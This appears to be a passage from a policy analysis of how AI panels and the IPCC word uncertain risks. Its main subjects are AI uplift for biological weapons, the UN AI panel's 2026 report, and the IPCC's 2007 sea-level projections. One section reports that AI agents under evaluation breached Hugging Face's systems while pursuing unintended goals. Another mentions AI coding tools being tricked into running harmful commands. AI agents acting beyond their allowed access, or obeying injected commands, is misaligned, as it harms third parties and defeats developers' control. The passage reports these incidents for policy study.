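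This uses only the fact that the main result was not significant. The AI group's slightly lower success rate would reduce her estimate further, while some other results would raise it.

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. On one basic skill, keeping cells alive, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 smaller steps within the tasks, and for 21 of them, more of the AI group than the internet group completed the step. (Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a shorter account by the same organisation, gives the count as 16 of 17.) These steps are weaker evidence of a benefit than the same number of independent results would be, because somebody who completes the early steps of a task is more likely to complete the later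 ones.

Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical single task, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. Based on these figures, AI probably gave some benefit, but the estimates deserve less weight than the main measure because the researchers chose the analysis after the trial.

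The upper end of the range may be the most useful number for policy, because it suggests that these models were unlikely to multiply a novice's success at a typical task by more than about 2.6. A company that writes only that it "could not rule out" helping novices gives no upper limit.

The paper's summary is a little firmer than this. Hong and colleagues write that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase" how often novices completed complex procedures, but brought "a modest performance benefit". The trial could not rule out a substantial increase for the core sequence, if a doubling counts as substantial, and the range for the modest benefit includes no benefit. It is hard to write a short sentence that is both clear and accurate, even about a pre-registered trial and with no panel of governments to satisfy.

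### What the trial leaves out

The trial's tasks were easier in some ways than the work facing someone trying to make a real weapon, because participants had a working laboratory and the materials they needed, and didn't have to combine the tasks into one project. They were harder in others, because participants could use the AI models only during laboratory sessions over eight weeks and had just four hours of training in how to use them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

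How the participants used the models helps to explain the result. They often got useful step-by-step instructions, but in one task the models frequently recommended the wrong materials. A beginner may miss such errors where an expert would notice them. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but was no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching a procedure teaches more than reading about it.

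Novices gain much more from AI on written and computer-based tasks than in the laboratory. Eight days after Hong and colleagues reported, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI outperformed an internet-only group, and even experts, on biological tasks done at a computer. Anthropic's trial with Claude Opus 4, in which participants wrote plans, also found a large effect. These results are compatible with the laboratory trial if AI improves novices' plans and answers much more than their practical work. The size of that difference is still uncertain because few participants in the laboratory trial succeeded.

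Experts had expected a much larger effect in the laboratory. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate prediction). Hong and colleagues report the forecast as 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group completing the core sequence. The survey shows that specialists will give numerical forecasts on this subject when asked, but a minister should treat those numbers with care, since the forecast was too high for both groups.

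### Newer models

By the time the results came out, all the models in the trial were at least six months old, and developers had released stronger ones. Such delays are hard to avoid. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with staff of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, notes that experiments like these are difficult to do well and can take months to plan and run.

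For newer models, a minister has to rely more on what developers say. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This is much firmer than saying that it could not rule out a risk. The statement concerns well-resourced groups rather than novices, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the finding of Hong and colleagues. Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Both are the company's judgements of its own product, and it set the threshold itself.

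Reflection, the developer of the Beam model, used a different comparison. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a small trial of whether novices got more help with planning from Beam than from Kimi K3, a rival model. This comparison measures how much one more release adds to the danger, which is reasonable to check before release. But if every developer compares its model with the latest rival, each release may appear to add little while the total help available to novices keeps growing. Measuring that total requires a comparison with the internet alone or with no AI at all.

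Reflection's participants did no laboratory work, and the result was not statistically significant. The company is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. Unless those trials are much larger than Hong and colleagues' trial or use easier tasks, they may also neither show nor rule out a doubling of novices' success.

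## The UN scientific panel's preliminary report of July 2026

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI makes its fullest statement about biological weapons on page 45 of its 58-page report, in a list of subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. It writes that AI "is progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for developing and deploying bioengineered agents, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. The executive summary omits both points and refers to biological misuse only by including the word "biotechnology" in a list.

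### A vote on the authors but not on the text

The General Assembly created the panel without a vote in August 2025. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The count does not include the other 72 of the Assembly's 193 members. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

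UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that the United States argued the panel went beyond the UN's mandate. Ukraine was concerned about the Russian nominee's ties to state institutions, according to the news aggregator Particle.news's *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*. Neither objection was about biological risk. The American scientists Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer serve on the panel in a personal capacity despite their government's opposition.

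Governments last had formal influence on the report when they voted to approve a list of 40 panel members, whom the Secretary-General had chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. Governments had no power to approve or reject the text, and the members promised not to take instructions from any government. At the launch, Bengio said that people with experience of the "political wrangling" over the IPCC's executive summary had advised the panel to keep science separate from policy.

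### A month and a half of writing

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its report on 1 July. In between, it met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. Ressa told reporters that the members wrote the text in "about a month and a half" and that its figures run through May.

Her words come from the United Nations' software-generated transcript of the launch, which is not an official record. It contains obvious errors, such as "Fact for the Future" for the Pact for the Future, a UN agreement. UN News (2026) quotes Secretary-General António Guterres in the same words as the transcript, but the exact wording of the co-chairs' remarks is less certain.

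Three people from the United Nations University helped draft and edit the report, and answered to the panel on its content. Nine rapporteurs came from other parts of the UN, including its telecommunications agency, UNESCO and the human rights office. None came from the World Health Organization or the UN's disarmament office, where one would expect people to know about biological threats.

The panel's account of its process mentions no outside reviewers and describes wider consultation with external experts as a later step. The International AI Safety Report, by contrast, goes through review by subject specialists, companies and government nominees. If the panel had no such review, it avoided the risk of AI companies softening sentences about their own models, but also missed the chance to have outside virologists correct errors.

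The text shows some signs of haste. The panel lists the 2026 International AI Safety Report twice in its references, under different numbers. It writes in the executive summary that over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but in the body it uses 1940. It also describes its members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", where it presumably meant "unanimous". These slips are minor, but they suggest that a minister should not read too much into an odd word, which may be a negotiated compromise or just a mistake.

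### Broad consensus, and whose disagreements appear

The panel describes its report as "a broad consensus among its members", none of whom has to endorse every point. The International AI Safety Report commits its contributors to less, since its disclaimer says it does not necessarily represent their views. Readers can assume that most of the UN panel's members accept most of the text, but they cannot tell whether all 40 or only a majority supported a particular sentence, such as the one about the expertise threshold.

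The panel also describes its mandate as documenting "international scientific consensus and disagreements". It records a few disagreements clearly:

- Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy range from a productivity gain of under 1 per cent over ten years to a roughly tenfold rise in output if AI automates all work.
- Young American workers in occupations exposed to AI have seen relative employment fall by about 15 per cent, while Danish studies find almost no effect on jobs or wages.
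- Some experts link recent election incidents to AI-enabled interference, and others contest that description.
- Some forecasters expect AI progress to speed up as developers use AI to write more of their code. The panel does not describe what other forecasters expect.

These are all disagreements in the wider field. The report attributes no differing view to a named member or a stated minority of the panel, and the panel mentions no procedure for recording dissent. The panel's promise to document disagreements may have covered only the scientific literature. But a rule that lets members reject individual points without saying which ones hides disagreements that the panel is well placed to describe.

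The panel gives a useful account of expert disagreement on economics. It gives the range of forecasts, identifies the studies, and explains that experts differ mainly over how labour markets will absorb AI, rather than whether AI will advance. It provides no similar account for biology, and does not mention the disputes Bengio and his colleagues described in February over the remaining practical barriers and whether AI mainly helps novices or experts.

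At the launch, Bengio said some researchers think AI has reached a plateau, though he saw no evidence of this, while others expect rapid progress to continue. In the report, the panel writes that progress has not slowed and may be accelerating, but does not mention the researchers who disagree.

### Every mention of biological risk

Apart from passages about medicine, agriculture and other peaceful uses, the report refers to biology or biotechnology in five places.

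| Place in the report | What the panel writes | Source it cites |
|---|---|---|
| Executive summary | AI "may allow novice private actors" to do harm in several fields, including "biotechnology" | None |
| Section 3.1, on long-term trends | AI will converge with other technologies, including biotechnology (harm is not mentioned) | None |
| Section 3.4, in a box on cyber capabilities | Risks include "potential assistance for private actors in the proliferation of biological or other threats" | First Key Update, October 2025 |
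| Section 4.1, on evidence gaps | AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy bioengineered agents, but the extent of the risk is "poorly understood" | None |
| Section 4.2, on the panel's mandate | Malicious use of biology is outside the mandate where it concerns the military | The General Assembly's resolution |

The executive summary lists biotechnology fifth of six fields, between disinformation and financial manipulation. A single "may" applies to all six, although the evidence for them differs greatly. Elsewhere in the summary, the panel writes that criminals have already used AI in cyberattacks, so "may" is too weak for that field. It is reasonable for biotechnology, but a minister cannot tell from the list that the possible harm there is far greater than from fraud.

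The sentence in the cyber box is vaguer. "Biological or other threats" could cover almost anything, and "potential assistance" does not indicate how much help people would get or with what. The panel attributes the point to "recent evaluation standards", but it cites the October 2025 Key Update, which reviews research and company decisions. It does not cite the February 2026 edition on this point, although that edition has seven pages on biological and chemical risks and the panel cites it several times on other subjects.

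The sentence about evidence gaps is the most informative of the five. It starts with "Studies show" and has no "may" or "some experts", which makes it about as firm as the January 2025 claim that AI was lowering some barriers. It also goes further than that claim, because it covers deploying biological agents as well as developing them. The panel does not identify the studies it means, and neither Anthropic's planning trial nor the laboratory trial of 153 novices tested whether people could deploy a biological agent.

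The report's statement of uncertainty is better than most because it specifies two unknowns, the extent of the risk and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberately caused pandemic. A minister can therefore see that the panel is unsure how large the danger is, but not whether AI reduces the expertise required. However, the panel does not suggest what research would help. By contrast, it says in the same list that AI's environmental effects lack standard measurement and reporting, which tells governments fairly precisely what to ask for.

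### How cyber risk compares

The panel gives no figure for biological risk, but its box on cyber capabilities, which runs over two pages, contains many. An AI model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video. Automated tools had run the faulty section of FFmpeg five million times without detecting the flaw.

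The Firefox web browser received 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. The panel calls this a 1,000 per cent surge, although its own figures give an increase of at least 1,300 per cent. On a test in which AI systems try to reproduce known software flaws, the best score rose from 22.6 to 83.1 per cent in a year. In two other passages, the panel reports that attackers could trick AI coding tools into running harmful commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts.

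Most of these numbers measure what a model can do rather than how much it helps an attacker, and none gives the probability of a serious cyberattack. The panel was therefore willing to publish capability results without an estimate of harm. It could have done the same for biology by reporting the virology troubleshooting test with a warning about its limits.

### Possible reasons for the difference

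Part of the explanation is that researchers can describe a software flaw in detail once developers have fixed it, whereas detailed results about pathogens can be dangerous to publish. But some biological results were public and safe to print. The Key Update that the panel cites in the cyber box reports that a model beat 94 per cent of experts at virology troubleshooting. The trial of 153 novices came out in February 2026, well before the panel stopped collecting figures, but is not in the panel's references.

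Lack of time could explain why the panel gave no source for its strongest biological claim and an older source for its vaguest one. It explains the lack of figures less convincingly, because the members found time to add cyber results from April. Three members had also worked on the February edition of the International AI Safety Report, so they could have pointed their colleagues to a ready summary. With seven domains to cover in a few weeks, the members may also have concentrated on what was in the news, and Anthropic's Mythos model and the software flaws it found were prominent that spring.

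The members' expertise is harder to assess because the report lists their countries but not their fields. The panel describes its disciplines as core technical AI, applied AI, safety and infrastructure, and AI policy, ethics and impact. At the launch, Ressa mentioned physicists, doctors, economists, computer scientists, a philosopher and a journalist, though this may not have been a full list. Neither list mentions biosecurity, and a panel with no specialist in it might well hesitate to write more than a few sentences on the subject.

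The members may also have disagreed about biology, though nothing in the report or the launch suggests that they did, and Ressa said that scientists from every region "arrived at the same place". Ressa also said that "the most contested findings demand the most evidence and the most negotiation", so negotiation could have reduced a disputed passage to very little. However, the panel gives a lot of space to loss of control over AI, on which expert opinion varies greatly. The sentence about the expertise threshold is also firmer than one would expect from a compromise between worried and sceptical members.

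The panel's restriction to non-military matters may have had some effect, since the panel specifically mentions chemical and biological misuse when explaining it. But cyberattacks also have military uses, and the panel still wrote about them at length.

Public evidence and the news probably explain most of the space the report gave to cyber risk. They do not explain why it contains no figures on biological risk, which could be due to lack of time, lack of expertise or disagreement. Drafts or minutes could help distinguish between these explanations.

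### "The floor of our concern"

According to the United Nations transcript, Ressa said of the report, "What you're receiving is the floor of our concern, not the ceiling," and called its contents "the minimum we all agree on". She explained that 40 scientists who have to agree "build toward the center" rather than drift towards the most alarming claim.

How a minister should interpret the report depends on whether it gives the minimum that all members accept or their central view. Suppose that five members put the chance of some harm at 1, 3, 10, 20 and 40 per cent. They all accept that the chance is at least 1 per cent, and the central view is 10 per cent. If the report gives the minimum, most members are more worried than it suggests, and the minister should adjust upwards. If it gives the central view, as many members are less worried as are more worried, and she has no reason to adjust.

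Ressa's description also fits poorly with the disclaimer. If no member has to endorse every point, some sentences may go further than some members would like, so the report is not strictly a minimum. She was speaking informally to reporters and may only have meant that the panel had avoided exaggeration.

Negotiation can also remove reassuring findings. A worried member might object to a sentence reporting that novices with AI did no better in the laboratory, just as a sceptical member might object to the 94 per cent figure. A text that satisfied both would omit both results, as the UN report does. There is no evidence that anyone proposed including them, but this possibility is a reason for a minister not to assume that consensus always makes a risk look smaller.

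Both co-chairs used plainer language than the panel's report. Ressa called the risks to societies, security and the human species already "too high", according to Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026). The panel's non-prescriptive mandate arguably excludes such judgements about how much danger is acceptable. She was talking about AI in general, so her remark is little evidence of her view on biological weapons.

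At the report's launch, Bengio referred to recent problems with cybersecurity and then said that "companies are worried about bio-risks". He attributed the worry to the companies, much as the Key Updates had done in 2025, and did not say whether he or the panel shared it. The panel's report does not mention the companies' worry. It notes that developers have begun to restrict models that exceed their own risk thresholds, but not that biological risk was the reason for some of the stricter safeguards.

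Ressa acknowledged that "careful, hedged, evidence-based warnings are quiet by nature" and argued that quiet messages lose to loud ones online. Her remedy was to give every government the same evidence and ask journalists to spread it. That can help a cautious warning reach more people, but the executive summary barely contains one about biological weapons.

### A one-sided evidence dilemma

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes in its executive summary that policymakers need evidence to make decisions, but that "by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late to make them". This covers only the danger of waiting, as does the panel's web page for the report. The International AI Safety Report also covers the danger of acting too early, which can entrench ineffective or harmful measures.

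The panel comes closer to this in section 3.7, where it says policymakers must either decide now "with insufficient scientific grounding" or wait until it may be too late. It spells out what could go wrong if they wait, but not if they decide now. For this passage it cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which covers what could go wrong in both cases.

In the earlier example of a minister deciding whether to require safeguards, the summary would be like telling her that a year without them could cause harm of 40, but not that they impose a burden of 5. Without the second number, requiring safeguards immediately always looks better, however unlikely the danger is.

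The omission may be a result of shortening. Elsewhere the panel recognises that rules have drawbacks, warning for example that banning generative AI for minors would conflict with useful applications in education and healthcare. It also writes that mistakes in governing AI "are not always reversible", which could apply to a bad law as well as to a missing one.

At the launch, the co-chairs were more balanced than their executive summary. Ressa said policy "fails when it waits for evidence, and it fails when it acts without it". Bengio, using AI's effect on jobs as an example, said governments should take early signs of danger seriously without basing all their choices on one possible future. Guterres, who is not a member of the panel, told governments "do not wait". Someone who read only the executive summary could reasonably think the panel was advising this too, although it gives no policy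 advice.

### The September brief on AI agents

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published an advance unedited version of its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026. The brief concerns an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), summarises the findings.

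According to the release, the brief does not predict a severe loss of control over AI, but it also does not treat the uncertainty "as evidence that these systems will stay controllable". The panel's July entry on biology has no such guidance on how to interpret uncertainty, so a minister who reads that the extent of the risk is "poorly understood" may take this as a reason either to worry or to relax.

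The panel could write a similar sentence about biological weapons. For example, it could say that it does not predict an attack by a novice using AI, and that it does not treat the shortage of laboratory evidence as a sign that AI gives no help. The minister would still not have a probability, but she would know how the panel wanted her to understand its uncertainty. The sentence would also help her interpret company statements that a risk "could not be ruled out".

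The brief also separates what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable systems. Bengio says in the release that researchers had warned of three conditions that could together lead to loss of control: an AI system has a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to act on it, and an environment that lets it do so. All three were present in this case. A brief on biology could use the same method by setting out separately what is known about people's intentions, the help AI gives them, and their access to materials and equipment.

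Such a brief would be harder to write, because the panel would have no comparable public incident to examine. This may be why the September release is much firmer than the July report is on biology. The release states, for instance, that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The panel reached that conclusion within months of a breach that investigators could study, whereas the evidence on biological misuse consists mainly of tests and small trials.

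In July the panel said it planned briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance measures, and possibly on the use of AI in space, quantum technology, the law and financial markets. The list omits biological risk, but it is a poor guide to whether the panel will return to biology. It also omitted the subject of the September brief, and the panel said it would respond to pressing issues as they arose.

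## Sea-level rise in the IPCC's 2007 report: a comparison from climate science

Unlike the AI panels, the IPCC keeps a public archive of drafts, and researchers have interviewed its authors. This makes it easier to see whether consensus drafting weakened a finding. The projection of sea-level rise in its 2007 report is one of the most closely studied findings. The authors left rapid changes in ice flow out of their main range because they could not agree how to quantify them. People then often quoted the top of that range, 59 centimetres, as a maximum.

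### The chapters and the summary

Scientists write the long chapters of an IPCC report, and governments "accept" them as a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of the subject. According to an IPCC fact sheet (2024), governments do not discuss the chapters line by line before accepting them. The short summary for policymakers needs line-by-line approval, which means that government delegates and the scientists meet to agree on each sentence. A delegate can therefore hold up a sentence until its wording changes, whereas a government's nominee to the International AI Safety Report can only comment.

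The IPCC's procedures also require review editors to ensure that an annex describes any significant scientific differences that remain (IPCC, 2024). Governments and scientists can issue formal minority reports on a summary, but Hulme notes in *Scientific Consensus-seeking* that they rarely do.

Mach, Freeman and colleagues compared summaries before and after government review and found that they generally grew, by at least 17 per cent. Line-by-line approval does not always weaken a text, but EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that large emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, succeeded in weakening the message of a later IPCC summary. To learn what approval did to a particular finding, one has to compare the versions from before and after it.

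### What the range left out

Sea level rises mainly because water expands as it warms and because ice on land melts or slides into the sea. In 2007 scientists could calculate the expansion and the surface melting reasonably well. They knew much less about the glaciers that carry ice from Greenland and Antarctica to the ocean. Some of these glaciers had recently sped up, and the computer models of the time could not reproduce the change.

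In the scientists' chapter, the IPCC (2007) projected that sea level would rise 18 to 38 centimetres by the 2090s under the lowest-emissions scenario and 26 to 59 centimetres under the highest. Each range covers the middle 90 per cent of the model results. The scientists said they could not assess how likely the ranges were, partly because they understood land ice too poorly.

The IPCC included some of the faster ice flow in its 2007 projections. It assumed that the recent speed-up would persist unchanged and add about 3.5 centimetres over 110 years. It also tried two other assumptions. If the speed-up faded, the sea would rise 2 centimetres less. If it grew in step with global temperature, the top of each projected range would increase by 10 to 20 centimetres, taking the highest figure to about 76 centimetres. The IPCC could not assess how likely any of the three assumptions was.

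The IPCC also warned that its projections might be too low. Between 1961 and 2003, the sea had risen by about 1.8 millimetres a year, and known causes explained all but about 0.7 millimetres of that.

### Before and after government approval

The approved summary gave the full range, 18 to 59 centimetres, in a table whose heading noted that the range excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". The text below added, "Larger values cannot be excluded". This is the same kind of statement as those about AI and novices, but the IPCC immediately explained that it understood the ice too poorly to give a likelihood, a best estimate or an upper bound.

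The final draft that the IPCC sent to governments was different:

| | Final draft | Approved summary |
|---|---|---|
| Range across the scenarios | 19 to 58 cm | 18 to 59 cm |
| Central estimates | Given for each scenario, from 28 to 43 cm | Removed |
| Comparison with the 2001 report | Projections are "smaller" | Midpoints within 10 per cent of the 2001 averages; ranges narrower |
| Effect if ice flow speeds up with warming | Adds 10 to 25 per cent of the central estimate | Adds 10 to 20 cm to the top of the range |
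| Still larger rises | Not mentioned | "Larger values cannot be excluded" |

For the highest-emissions scenario, 10 to 25 per cent of the central estimate is about 4 to 11 centimetres. The approved caveat was therefore more explicit and gave a larger figure, though the two figures are not quite comparable because the percentage is added to the middle of the range and the approved figure to the top.

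The approved text was less reassuring than the draft, the opposite of what we would expect if governments had watered down this finding. The two texts do not show who asked for the changes, and the scientists may have proposed some of them, since they also revised their numbers slightly. But the scientists had already made the most important omission, leaving out any further acceleration in ice flow, before delegates began discussing the summary.

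### How readers took the numbers

RealClimate (2007), a blog by climate scientists, said some newspapers had incorrectly reported that the IPCC had cut its projection from 88 centimetres to 59. Others reported a cut to 43 centimetres. That number matches the highest central estimate in the unapproved draft, so some reporters may have seen a leaked copy.

Comparing the 2007 projections with the 2001 report's figure of 88 centimetres was misleading because the two reports treated uncertainty differently. The IPCC's scientists wrote that the ranges would have been similar if the 2001 report had used the same method. Reports that the IPCC had cut its projections also left out the caveat about ice.

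RealClimate (2010) listed four broad assessments and several journal papers that had concluded the sea could rise by more than a metre by 2100. These show that other experts were willing to quantify what the IPCC had left out, but they are also projections and do not prove that 59 centimetres was too low.

The IPCC raised its sea-level projections in 2013, and the top of its "likely" range for high emissions was roughly 1 metre. The IPCC defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66 per cent, which leaves up to a one-in-three chance of an outcome outside the range. A journalist for *Science*, quoted in the letter *Sea Level Rise by 2100*, summarised the projections as 40 to 60 centimetres by late in the century, with a "worst case of 1 meter by 2100". Treating the top of a "likely" range as the worst case is much the same mistake as in 2007.

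### Whether the search for consensus was to blame

Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, argued that governments now needed the IPCC to explore uncertainty fully more than to establish consensus. A panel that seeks agreement concentrates on the outcomes its members expect, and policymakers then fix on the numbers for those outcomes. In extracts on the news site Grist, Oppenheimer and colleagues accept that the IPCC's chapters explained the limitations, but say that the caveats in its summaries were "often cryptic or lost entirely".

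They compared the case with damage to the ozone layer. Scientists had projected ozone loss since 1974 with models that nearly all omitted certain chemical reactions. Some researchers worried about the omission, but assessments played it down until other scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. The omitted reactions turned out to explain the hole.

Oppenheimer and his co-authors wanted the IPCC to use other methods for sea level where models failed, such as asking experts for their own estimates. They also suggested short special reports by small groups, perhaps even by competing teams.

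Some of the IPCC's scientists objected. *A closer look at the IPCC report* (Solomon and colleagues, 2008) said that the article contained "several misleading statements" and wrongly suggested that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk. It pointed to the warnings in the summary. *Response* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2008) replied that readers notice a number in a prominent table but often ignore the qualifications around it.

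Solomon and her colleagues were right about the text of the summary, which disclosed the omission twice, once in the table's heading. Oppenheimer and his colleagues were right about how people used the summary, but readers' habit of dropping caveats does not show that the search for consensus caused the omission.

Interviews with the IPCC authors give better evidence on that. *The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) examines why the IPCC gave no estimate in 2007 for the loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet, although it had given a long-term one in 2001. The interviewees agreed that the main reason was new observations that had undermined the models. New writing teams and a new chapter structure made the uncertainty harder to handle. According to extracts published by the climate scientist Judith Curry in *On the rapid disintegration of projections*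 (2012), the interviewees never mentioned pressure to reach a consensus. People do not always notice such pressure, but this still counts against the 2007 argument. Oppenheimer, to his credit, co-wrote both papers.

Other IPCC authors, who assessed how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, reported disagreement that year by giving a wide range of outcomes with probabilities. A different working group in the IPCC (2007) assessment stated "medium confidence" that warming of 1 to 4°C would cause at least partial loss of the Greenland ice sheet, and possibly the West Antarctic one. It put the resulting sea-level rise at 4 to 6 metres or more, over centuries to millennia. Consensus procedures therefore did not prevent the IPCC from giving numbers for poorly understood outcomes, although they allowed one group of authors to give none.

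### Erring on the side of least drama

Scientists' own habits could also explain the caution. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argue that scientists value restraint and therefore demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. They call the result "erring on the side of least drama". The climate scientist James Hansen had earlier complained of "scientific reticence" about sea level and warned of "a danger in excessive caution" (Hansen, 2007).

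On this view, a scientist writing alone would also be too cautious. Brysse and her co-authors suspect that the tendency is stronger in groups, but they call for more research on this.

Their main evidence comes from comparing projections with what happened. In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer sea ice also shrank faster than the models projected. None of the IPCC's projections had included the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, which would add to warming.

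They also describe how scientists learn to fear false alarms. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told the researchers that scientists' best guesses for many of the IPCC's scenarios were worse than what they published.

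According to Brysse and her colleagues, the sea-level authors had at least four options in 2007. They could use the existing ice models with warnings, print several rough estimates, present their range as a probable lower bound, or leave out any further acceleration of the ice. They chose the last, which was the least alarming. A minister would have read the same 18 to 59 centimetres differently if it had been labelled a "probable lower bound", much as Ressa's description of the UN report as a "floor" changes how one reads its findings on AI.

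There are good objections to this argument. The comparisons cover few cases, and some of them use much of the same data. They also cover short periods. The IPCC's scientists wrote that natural variation from decade to decade might account for about 1 millimetre a year of the rise between 1993 and 2003, so part of the apparent underestimate may have been due to chance. Several scientists who wrote the 2007 report defended their decision as the best judgement they could make with the information they had. Most of the higher estimates that critics cite appeared too late for them to use.

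The IPCC has also overstated some changes. Brysse and her colleagues acknowledge that its first report, in 1990, projected more warming than followed, and that its median projection of sea-level rise was also too high. Another part of the 2007 assessment claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, and the IPCC admitted in 2010 that the claim was poorly substantiated. Hicks and Ward describe how errors in that assessment led the IPCC to invite the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, to review its procedures. IPCC findings therefore do not always understate the danger, though the record suggests that they tend to for sea level.

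### Reporting the extreme outcome separately

In 2021 the IPCC improved how it reported what it could not quantify well, by stating it separately from the likely range. For very high emissions, it gave a likely rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100. It added that a rise approaching 2 metres by then "cannot be ruled out", and labelled this "low confidence".

The IPCC uses "confidence" to describe how good the evidence is and how far experts agree, and "likelihood" to describe probability. "Low confidence" in a 2-metre rise therefore does not mean that the rise is improbable, although a minister could easily read it that way. The statement still gives no probability, but it is far more useful for planning than the 2007 version because it specifies how large the rise could be, by when, under what emissions, and what the scientists don't understand.

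More observations may not settle the matter soon. Kopp, DeConto and colleagues (2017), in *Evolving Understanding of Antarctic Ice-Sheet Physics and Ambiguity in Probabilistic Sea-Level Projections*, modelled the collapse of tall ice cliffs, which can significantly raise sea-level projections for high emissions. They found that today's visible ice loss has little correlation with losses late in the century. A separate statement is useful in such cases because it gives ministers the extreme outcome while scientists still disagree about it.

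### What carries over to AI and biology

Government delegates cannot soften the AI panels' texts at a plenary meeting, but the 2007 case suggests that this is a limited safeguard against understatement, because the scientists made the main omission themselves. Scientists on the AI panels may well share the preference for restraint that Brysse and her colleagues describe. They also face the same choice of whether to leave out what they cannot measure or give a rough estimate.

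Climate scientists can compare old projections with decades of sea-level measurements. It would be much harder to find out whether findings on AI and biological weapons risk err in one direction. Nobody has a comparable record of biological attacks that depended on AI, and several years without such an attack would not show that the warnings were exaggerated. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, also consider AI's effects harder to measure and predict than those of climate change.

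The risk from AI and biological weapons is also harder to estimate than sea-level rise because attackers, unlike glaciers, can respond to forecasts and defences. A person planning an attack can read the same reports as a minister, switch to a better AI model, and look for a route that the defences do not cover, so even a good estimate of the risk could soon be out of date.

Outsiders could also challenge the IPCC quickly because they had the same published measurements and could calculate their own projections. Much of the evidence on AI and biological weapons is secret or unsafe to publish, so few outsiders could show that a panel's wording was too cautious or too alarming.

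Shortening a finding may also make a risk look larger to readers. The press release for the 2026 AI report kept a warning about novices but left out the practical barriers that made the danger look smaller. In 2007, by contrast, readers remembered a sea-level figure and forgot the warning that it might be too low.

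## Critics of the wording, and what clearer wording would look like

In 2024, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues concluded in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that the models of the time "do not pose an immediate risk". In December 2025, Brent and McKelvey wrote that AI models are "already capable of guiding motivated users to develop biological weapons". Bengio and colleagues cite both groups in the 2026 report, and either group could accept most of its statements about biological weapons.

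### The argument that the risk is already here

Brent and McKelvey asked three AI models from 2024 for guidance on producing a live virus in the laboratory and judged the models' instructions accurate. They also identified "elements of success" in technical projects, such as acquiring materials and carrying out procedures, that a model can describe in words. If such descriptions are enough, a beginner can do without much of the tacit knowledge that people normally gain through laboratory work, and assessments that treat this knowledge as a barrier are too reassuring. Zhang and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their trial of computer-based tasks, writing that expertise which used to be a natural barrier "can be externalized to a general-purpose model".

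The conversations show what the models can explain, but not whether a beginner could follow the explanation. Brent and McKelvey give the example of a Norwegian extremist who taught himself to make explosives, but one success shows only that an amateur can master a difficult technical task, not how many others tried and failed.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar, gives the best reply. She also wrote one of the two 2014 works that Bengio and colleagues cite on the remaining barriers. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes how Soviet scientists sent detailed protocols and samples for an anthrax weapon to a plant in Kazakhstan. The plant's staff still took five years to produce the weapon. They had to adapt the process to local equipment and conditions, and they needed some of the designers to come and work beside them.

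She argues that some tacit knowledge cannot be put into words. Skilled people do important things without noticing, and teams know things that no single member knows. A beginner also cannot tell when a model's advice is wrong. This fits the laboratory trial of 153 novices, in which AI models often recommended the wrong materials for one task.

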